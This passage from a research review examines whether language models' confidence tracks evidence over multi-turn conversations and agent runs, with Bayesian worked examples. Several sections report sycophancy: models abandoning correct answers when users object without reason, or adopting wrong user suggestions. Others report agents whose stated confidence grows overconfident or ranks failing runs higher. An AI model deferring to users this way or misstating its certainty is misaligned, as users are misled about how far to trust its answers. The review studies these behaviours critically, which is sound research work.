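Zhang and colleagues also measured the models' confidence in the true answer at each turn, whether or not the model had guessed it. This usually rose more steadily than confidence in the current guess. For Llama 70B's sample agreement on the city game, τ was 0.03 for the guess and 0.63 for the true answer. The same model's stated confidence was an exception, with τ falling from 0.17 to −0.11. Confidence in the guess can drop when the guess changes. If a model gives Kuala Lumpur 0.6 and then, after another clue, gives Bogor 0.5, the numbers refer to different cities, so the drop doesn't mean that the model has lost track of the evidence.

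### Turns that add nothing

A model could appear to follow the evidence by raising its confidence every time the user says something. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a turn's real clue with a placebo, such as a statement that the city contains buildings. A placebo doesn't change the chance of guessing correctly, so confidence should not change. The table shows average confidence, in percent, for some of the city game results.

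| Method and model | Before the turn | After a placebo | After the real clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), Qwen2.5 72B | 51.98 | 66.59 | 81.25 |
| P(True), Llama 3.1 8B | 73.63 | 85.38 | 83.32 |
| P(Sufficient), Llama 3.1 70B | 14.27 | 2.97 | 27.58 |
| P(Sufficient), Qwen2.5 72B | 64.96 | 53.16 | 51.98 |
| Sample agreement, Llama 3.1 70B | 52.42 | 53.18 | 72.33 |

The placebo raised P(True) by 14.61 points in Qwen 72B, half as much as the real clue did. In Llama 8B, it raised P(True) by more than the real clue did.

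P(Sufficient) fell from 14.27 to 2.97 in Llama 70B. Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, a sign that it responds to evidence and not to length. But the earlier clues are still there and still true, so a fall of 11 points is also a mistake. Across the four models, a placebo in the city game changed P(Sufficient) by an average of 11.5 points in either direction, and sample agreement by only 2.2. P(Sufficient) did better on 20Q, where placebos lowered it by 1 to 7 points and real clues raised it by 13 to 21 in three of the four models.

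In Qwen 72B, a real clue about the city lowered P(Sufficient) from 64.96 to 51.98, slightly more than the placebo did. This is hard to reconcile with the τ of 0.84 for the same model and game, unless the two tests used different turns. Either way, the method doesn't reliably distinguish a useful clue from a useless one in every model.

Asking again also adds no information. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) put 200 TriviaQA questions to Qwen2.5 7B, then asked it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Five right answers became wrong and no wrong answer became right, so accuracy hardly changed. Yet stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average and length-normalised sequence probability rose by 0.14, while P(True) changed by less than 0.01. An operator would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether the model had become more sure from stated confidence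 and from sequence probability. Among the models Tran checked, stated confidence fell only in this one, but sequence probability also rose in most of the others when the user merely repeated the request.

### The same clues in a summary

Confidence can also change when only the format of the information changes. Zhang and colleagues had a model condense the clues up to each turn into a sentence or two, and gave the tested models this summary instead of the dialogue. Accuracy was similar in both formats. On 20Q, the summary raised it from 25.0% to 27.2% for Llama 8B and lowered it from 33.9% to 32.3% for Llama 70B. Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that models do worse when they are given a task in pieces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they did not see this effect because their games need no complicated arithmetic.

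Confidence changed far more. P(Sufficient) for Qwen 7B on 20Q fell from 63% with the dialogue to 13% with the summary. On the city game, P(True) for Llama 8B fell from 81% to 52%, but stated confidence for Llama 70B rose from 81% to 88%. If a model is about equally accurate in both formats, confidence levels this different cannot both be calibrated.

The paper concludes that summaries worsen the calibration of P(Sufficient) in smaller models and improve it in larger ones, but this is probably because the labels for the two Llama models were swapped. For example, it reports an InfoECE of 9.8 for Llama 70B on the 20Q summaries, where the model's average P(Sufficient) was 15% and its accuracy was 32%. A 17-point gap between these averages makes an InfoECE of 9.8 very unlikely. With the labels exchanged, summaries worsened calibration in Llama 70B and improved it in Llama 8B and Qwen 72B, so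 there is no clear effect of model size.

### How a turn counter can score perfectly

A serious weakness of InfoECE is that it compares only averages within each stage. Suppose the clues so far give Kuala Lumpur a probability of 0.6, and Bogor, Bandung, Chiang Mai and Mandalay 0.1 each. The next clue reveals whether the city is a national capital. In 60% of games it is, and confidence in Kuala Lumpur should rise to 1. In the other 40%, Kuala Lumpur is ruled out, four equally likely cities remain, and confidence in the new guess should fall from 0.6 to 0.25. Average accuracy after this clue is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70.

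A model could ignore the clue's content and report a confidence of 0.6 before the clue and 0.7 after it in every game. The table compares this turn counter with a model that updates correctly.

| Model | InfoECE | Average τ | Brier score after the clue | AUROC after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the clue | 0 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| Counts turns | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The turn counter scores perfectly on both of Zhang and colleagues' demands, while the model that reasons correctly gets a poor τ. Further evidence raises confidence in the best guess *on average*, here from 0.6 to 0.7, but in a single conversation a model that reasons correctly must sometimes lower its confidence. Kendall's τ penalizes every such fall. The Brier score and AUROC distinguish the two models, and so would a placebo, which would raise the turn counter's confidence as much as a real clue.

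*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) uses a measure called ECE@T, which computes calibration error separately at each turn number. It doesn't require knowing how long the conversation will last, but a method that only counts turns and reports the average accuracy for each would still have zero calibration error.

Low accuracy on these games also gives an advantage to any method that tends to report low confidence. A method that always reported 0 would have an InfoECE about equal to the model's accuracy, which was between 13% and 19% on the city game. By this estimate, it would beat all five methods, including P(Sufficient), for three of the four models on that game and for both Qwen models on 20Q. This advantage may explain part of P(Sufficient)'s success, but not its low error on Llama 70B, where always reporting 0 would have scored about 19.

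P(Sufficient) also differs from the probability that a guess is correct, because it estimates whether the information so far is enough to determine the answer. In the opening example, more than one city fits until the last clue, so a perfect judge of sufficiency would report 0, 0, 0 and 1. The chance of being right is 0.02, 0.10, 0.50 and 1, so this judge would have an InfoECE of 15.5 points. With two cities left, a report of 0 may well be what an assistant needs to decide whether to ask another question, but a user deciding whether to believe the guess needs to know that it has a 50% chance of being right.

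### Confidence that changes as much as the chance of success

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, replace the demand that confidence should rise with a better one. When the evidence changes, confidence should change by the same amount as the chance of answering correctly, in whichever direction that is. They show that the squared error of confidence c against the chance of success p splits into two parts:

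average of (c − p)² = average of (c̄ − p̄)² + average of [(c − c̄) − (p − p̄)]²

Here c̄ and p̄ are the average confidence and average chance of success for one question over all the sets of evidence it appears with. The first part is the error in judging how hard the question is overall, and the second is the error in following the evidence. Suppose a model's chance of success is 0.1 with each of two sets of evidence and 0.7 with a third. A constant confidence of 0.3 makes the first part zero and can be perfectly calibrated, but the second part is still 0.08.

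To test this, Li and colleagues showed models the same question with different evidence. One question was who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. Three paragraphs together identify the religion as Islam, the convert as Ali, and the arbitrator as Abu Musa Ashaari. Except when they showed the question alone, the researchers replaced any missing paragraphs with irrelevant text, so that the model couldn't tell from the number of paragraphs whether evidence was missing. The model chose between answering and seeking more information, and the researchers used the probability of "answer" as its confidence before it had written any answer.

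On questions built as a chain like this one, the first two paragraphs raised the untrained score to 0.71, although the model was right only 6% of the time. The questions became answerable only with the last paragraph. *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) describes a related effect, in which one confirmed fact towards a multi-step answer *increases* the rate of confident wrong answers until the model has the remaining facts. A model can therefore be more misleading partway through a conversation than at the start, even when the conversation is adding correct information.

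Li and colleagues then trained the models' scores to match the fraction of ten sampled answers that were right with each set of evidence. The 0.71 fell to 0.16. They tested four models, Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, on multi-step questions and two sets of medical cases. In one case, a newborn with a blocked bowel, Qwen3.5 9B diagnosed the disease correctly 40% of the time from the history and an X-ray, and every time once it also had the biopsy. Before training, its confidence was 0.99 without the biopsy and 1.00 with it. After training, it was 0.51 without the biopsy and 0.97 with it.

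The training lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained confidence score, but by only 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling of that confidence score. It helped more with making confidence follow the evidence. For Qwen3.8 27B on the multi-step questions, the training raised the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success from 0.27 to 0.72, while Platt scaling reached only 0.42.

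The training carried over only partly to new material. Qwen3.5 9B, trained on medical exam cases and tested on hospital admissions, ranked the admissions better than before training, but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167 because its confidence still reflected the lower success rate of the exam cases. Li and colleagues also prepared all the evidence in advance, so they haven't shown that the score works when a model chooses its own questions in a live conversation.

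### Long runs by agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching for documents or moving objects around a simulated house. Its confidence at each step is a forecast that the whole task will succeed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured these forecasts during runs of up to 50 steps, far longer than the guessing games, which averaged seven or eight turns.

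On 300 HotpotQA questions with Qwen2.5 32B, a turn counter, which converts the step number alone into a probability of success, had a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.125 for the agent's stated confidence. Its AUROC was only 0.562, so it was almost useless for telling which runs would succeed. Adding the run's final length as an input raised AUROC to 0.645, but a live system has neither that length nor the stages that InfoECE uses.

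The agent's stated confidence was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, both larger errors than its pooled error of 0.125. Fitting one correction to all the steps together reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence at late steps. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66% for the first model, but was overconfident throughout. Its overconfidence grew from about 25 points early in a run to 61 points late in the run, although the late figure is based on only 13 measurements.

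The same drift appeared in household tasks with a limit of 50 steps:

| Model | Confidence minus success, steps 1–10 | Steps 41–50 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | −12 points | +42 points | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +30 points | +83 points | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Llama's stated confidence was worse than useless for ranking, because the runs it was surer about were more likely to fail.

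The step number predicts so well here because successful runs end early. Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest type it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An agent still working at step 45 is therefore probably failing, and its confidence should usually have fallen by then. Requiring confidence to rise with every turn makes sense in conversations where someone supplies useful facts, such as a guessing game in which each turn brings another clue, but it would be wrong for an agent that is stuck.

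Two other proposals use more than the latest step of a run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) bases confidence on token probabilities from the whole run, since an early mistake may not be apparent from a fluent final action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the agent itself by scoring its confidence at every step against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule, which rewards the agent for lowering its forecast as soon as a run starts to go wrong.

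## Confidence when the user disagrees or argues back

A helpful clue usually makes a model's answer more likely to be right, and an objection usually makes it less likely. How much less depends on how reliable the user is. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the user replies "That's wrong". If this user disputes 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives

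P(right given the objection) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 = 0.57

The model should lower its confidence to 0.57 but keep its answer, since all the other answers together have a probability of only 0.43.

The rule is easier to apply to odds:

odds after the objection = odds before × (share of right answers disputed / share of wrong answers disputed)

In the example, the objection changes the odds from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, which lowers confidence from 0.8 to about 0.57. A user who objects to every answer, right or wrong, has a ratio of 1, so confidence should stay at 0.8. Acceptance is also evidence, so if the user doesn't object, confidence should rise to 0.64/0.72, or 0.89. If the user merely repeats the objection, confidence should stay near 0.57. Dividing the odds by three again would lower it to 0.31, which would treat the repetition as an independent objection from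 a second person.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user more than the evidence warrants. A model that abandons Canberra after this user says "That's wrong" once is sycophantic, but one that only lowers its confidence to 0.57 isn't. In practice, it's usually unknown how often a user is right. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing this figure by attributing the same opinion first to an unnamed third party and then to the user. It counts any extra shift towards the opinion when it comes from the user as sycophancy, and reports such shifts in several models on three kinds of judgment, including how a negotiation would end. It also checks whether a model's final probability follows by Bayes' rule from the model's own earlier estimates. Some models respond too weakly to evidence in general, and sycophancy can reduce their error by accident.

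### A critic of known accuracy

An experimenter can also tell the model how reliable its critic is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it another model's choice and that model's accuracy, which they varied from 50% to 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy freely.

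If Gemma has a confidence of 0.8 and a critic with 70% accuracy picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

With two options, a model should switch answers only if the critic's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched much too easily when the researchers hid its first answer from it. Unless its confidence had been above 0.77, it usually switched even when the opposing critic had 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance. For critics with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96 instead of 0.60 and 0.70. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

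The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

A model in an ordinary conversation can see its earlier answers, so the right-hand column is closer to real use. Seeing its answer made Gemma 21 points too confident without any advice. After an objection, this boost slightly outweighed the overreaction to criticism, leaving Gemma 9 points too confident in the challenged answer. It changed that answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o made both errors too. The net error is small because two large errors happen to offset each other, so it may be larger in other settings.

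### Objections from a script

Models aren't told how accurate a real user is, and most tests of objections use scripted messages instead of real users. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* tested three small models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. After each answer, the script sent one of eight kinds of message at random, such as "Are you certain about that?" or "That is a stupid response!" One kind proposed a different answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer, or after five turns.

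The study's measure, ECE@T, covers one turn at a time:

ECE@T = Σ (n_Tk / n_T) × |acc_Tk − conf_Tk|, summed over the bins k

Here n_T is the number of conversations that reach turn T, n_Tk is the number of answers at turn T that fall in bin k, and acc_Tk and conf_Tk are the accuracy and average confidence of the answers in that bin.

Under the stopping rule, only answers that the model keeps after the first objection reach a third turn, so later turns cover only the more firmly held answers. Only the change from the first turn to the second shows the effect of an objection on all the questions.

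On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama's length-normalised sequence probability rose from 6.43 percentage points at the first turn to 26.41 at the second. It rose by 14.24 points on SciQ and 10.30 on Natural Questions, although the paper's results table implies 10.85 for Natural Questions. Llama had become overconfident, and in an average of 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer went from right to wrong. These figures are the best of five random runs, so a typical run may differ. Averaged over the datasets and all the methods the study compared with its own, ECE rose by 10.1 points for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen, but only 2.9 for Gemma.

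The script objected to right and wrong answers alike, so its objections carried almost no information. By the Bayesian standard, they gave the models no reason to change their answers or their confidence. But a model can't know that it is talking to a script. If it lowered its confidence from 0.80 to 0.57, ECE@T would count the change as underconfidence, even though the same change would be exactly right with the user in the opening example. ECE@T therefore measures a model's calibration with one kind of user.

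### Why confidence can rise as the answer gets worse

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05. If the user says "That's wrong" and the model rules out Canberra, Sydney's probability rises to 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. The model is now more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one, even though the user gave it no facts about Australia.

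Some figures in the same study support this explanation. The researchers also computed the probability of each later answer given only the original question. In the example, Sydney's probability would stay at 0.25. The table compares the ECE, in percentage points, with and without the rest of the conversation.

| Model | Whole conversation, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Original question only, turn 1 | Turn 2 |
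|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.43 | 26.41 | 7.56 | 8.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.10 | 33.38 | 23.58 | 24.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.20 | 15.46 | 9.17 | 10.28 |

When the probability depends only on the question, the objection hardly affects calibration in any of the three models. The two halves of the table come from separate sets of results, and the paper doesn't name the dataset for the second. It is almost certainly TriviaQA, because another method's first- and second-turn scores are identical in both sets for Llama and Qwen, and off by exactly one point for Gemma. At the first turn the question is the whole conversation, so the two versions should agree. They differ by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is a rough guide to the noise in the comparison and far smaller than Llama's 18-point gap at the second turn.

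This suggests that the probability of an answer given the conversation partly measures whether the model is deferring to the user. It estimates how likely the model is to give that answer to someone who has just objected, which isn't the same as how likely the answer is to be true. Copying the user's words can't be the main cause, because only one of the eight kinds of message proposed an answer.

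Ignoring the conversation works here only because the objections carry no information about whether the answer is correct. The user's objection in the opening example does, so a probability based on the question alone would stay at 0.80 when it should fall to 0.57.

Tran used a different method, objections that named a wrong answer, and found a similar effect. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on 195 TriviaQA questions.

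| Confidence | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.230 | 0.411 | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | 0.497 | 0.375 | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Sequence probability lost most of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The lower ECE for stated confidence is misleading, because average confidence stayed about 0.3 below accuracy throughout. P(True) remained the most reliable, falling by 0.85 on average when Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But the scripted objections raised the ECE of P(True) from 31 to 38 points for the same model on the same dataset, so its reliability may depend on the wording of the prompt or the objection.

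Tran also tested objections and suggested answers separately. Qwen had answered 119 of 200 questions correctly. When the user said only "I think that's wrong," Qwen abandoned 71 of those correct answers and corrected only 12 of its 81 mistakes. When the user suggested an answer without calling Qwen mistaken, wrong suggestions replaced 77 of the 119 correct answers, and right suggestions corrected 57 of the 81 mistakes. Qwen accepted about 65% of the wrong suggestions and 70% of the right ones, so whether a suggestion was correct made little difference to whether Qwen accepted it.

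### Training a probe for each turn

*MTCal*, the remedy that *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* proposes, is a probe that estimates the chance that the latest answer is right. Its training minimizes

loss = average of (c − acc_Tk)²

Here c is the probe's confidence, and acc_Tk is the accuracy of all training answers from the same turn that have a similar sequence probability. The table shows ECE in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

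| Method | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 6.43 | 26.41 |
| Platt scaling | 12.93 | 26.44 |
| Sample agreement | 19.77 | 28.10 |
| Stated confidence | 21.96 | 41.72 |
| P(True) | 22.87 | 32.47 |
| Probe trained on all turns together | 6.60 | 21.29 |
| MTCal | 5.04 | 2.31 |

With 1,000 test questions spread evenly over ten bins, even perfect calibration would produce an ECE of about 3 points by chance, so 2.31 is about as low as we could expect on this test. The probe trained on all turns together did much worse, which shows that most of the gain comes from treating each turn separately.

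Histogram binning with a separate table for each turn is simpler than a probe and might work as well, because the probe's training target depends only on the turn and the range of sequence probability. The study doesn't compare the two methods. The Brier score improved much less than ECE, from 0.222 to 0.200 over all turns.

A probe trained on TriviaQA conversations worked nearly as well on the other two datasets, but the scripted user behaved the same way in all three. In one example, Llama was asked who the first monarch of the House of Lancaster was. MTCal's confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.75 while Llama kept answering Henry IV through two objections, then fell to 0.44 when Llama switched to Henry of Grosmont. A changed answer is a good sign of a mistake when the user's objections don't depend on whether the answer is right. If the user objected mainly to mistakes, a change would often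 be an improvement, and a probe trained to lower its confidence after changes would be misleading.

*ConfChat* uses MTCal's confidence to choose the answer itself. At each step, the system takes the five most probable tokens and scores each one:

score = 0.4 × probability + 0.6 × MTCal confidence

From the second turn on, the system also adds the scores that tokens received when the model had seen only the question, which pulls it back towards its first answer. Accuracy rose by 1.3% on average at the first turn and stayed fairly stable under pressure, but a model that ignored its user completely would be just as stable. The scripted objections never have a good reason behind them, so the test can't show whether ConfChat would still accept a valid correction.

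### Including the user in the correction

Another approach is to learn from data how much a user's suggestion is worth. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, extend Platt scaling with separate terms for different kinds of user behaviour:

log-odds of corrected confidence = (A + A_u) × L + B + B_u

Here L is the model's raw confidence on a logarithmic scale, and u indicates whether the user made no suggestion, suggested an answer without saying how sure they were, or suggested one and claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure. Ordinary Platt scaling uses only A and B.

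The researchers tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B, on difficult question-answering tests and on forecasts of how a conversation would end. They controlled how many of the suggestions the models received were right. On the forecasts, Llama's accuracy fell by 45 points when every suggestion was wrong and rose by 31 when every suggestion was right. Qwen's accuracy fell by 21 points and rose by 18.

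The table shows the percentage by which each method's Brier score on question answering beat the score from always forecasting the average accuracy.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Ordinary Platt scaling | With user terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 13.1 |

The extra terms helped mainly when users were usually right. These results leave out users who said how sure they were, so the improvement came only from knowing whether the user had made a suggestion. The method comes close to the Bayesian standard because the fitted terms reflect how good the suggestions were in the graded data. But it works only if new users are about as reliable as those in that data, so a correction fitted on experts would give too much credit to answers suggested by beginners.

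Sicilia and colleagues also found that token probabilities usually predicted correctness at least as well after a suggestion as without one. This is less reassuring than it sounds because they refitted the correction for each proportion of suggestions that were correct, and when a model follows a user who is always wrong, its mistakes are easy to predict.

Recalibration may not fully correct a model that has learned to agree with users. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared three models, one of them fine-tuned to be sycophantic. That model needed the largest correction, and some of its calibration error remained afterwards.

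### Arguing with another model

Models don't always back down when challenged. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions, and had each model privately rate its chance of winning as the debate went on. This test needs no answer key because the two sides' true chances must add up to 100%, so calibrated debaters' ratings would average 50%.

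The models' average rating of their chance of winning rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate, so overconfidence grew from 23 points to 33. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' ratings were at least 75%. When the researchers told the models that each side had a 50% chance, the average rating still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

The debating models became more confident over three rounds of objections. Gemma was more confident when shown its own answer, and a similar effect may be part of the reason here, since each round adds more of the model's own arguments to its context. But a debater has to defend a side, and confidence in winning a debate differs from confidence that a factual answer is right. The debates also covered only six motions, so the results may not apply to arguments in general.

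Argument can also make answers more accurate. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answer 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When the models disagreed, they criticised each other's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. The objections came with reasons, from a model that was right about four times out of five, so changing an answer in response was often correct.

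### Newer models

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) found large differences in how newer models respond to being challenged. They asked four leading models 200 reasoning and maths questions, replied "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" to the answers, and also asked for numerical confidence. Some models abandoned correct answers under pressure, while others kept them and gave confidence that better matched correctness. Differences in the models' initial accuracy didn't fully explain these results.

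Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far the wording of a reply follows the user's opinion. They wrote over 11,000 prompts about 349 claims, with users who sounded anywhere from sceptical to convinced but offered no new evidence. Two judge models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply conveyed. For each claim, the researchers fitted

log-odds of the reply = α + β × log-odds of the prompt

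The score is the average β times 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion doesn't affect the reply, and a score of 20 means the reply moves a fifth as far as the user's opinion does.

In August 2026, the leading models' scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. A model with a score of 28 that conveys a probability of 30% to a user who is 20% sure of a claim would convey about 48% to a user who is 80% sure. When users gave the models a task that took the claim for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. The ranking is more dependable than the exact values, because every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one model than on prompts written by another. The score doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't account for whether the claims are true.

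A low sycophancy score could come from good judgment or from stubbornness. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested for this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with an added claim supporting one option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed wrong claims more often as the stated accuracy of the source rose, as Bayes' rule requires. They also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Telling the models that a private grader would see their answer and the user would not made little difference, so seeking the user's approval doesn't seem to explain much of this behaviour.

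The researchers then included questions that the models had got wrong and claims that would correct them. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a reliable source's answer 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Opus looks far less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the well-supported claims, including corrections it should have accepted. Instructions to resist the user lowered both rates. These percentages count only changed answers, so they don't show whether a model that kept its answer became suitably less sure of it.

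In two small open models, giving in to users and accepting correct answers from reliable sources depended partly on the same weights. Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to giving in to users in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen2.5 7B. Both models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources.
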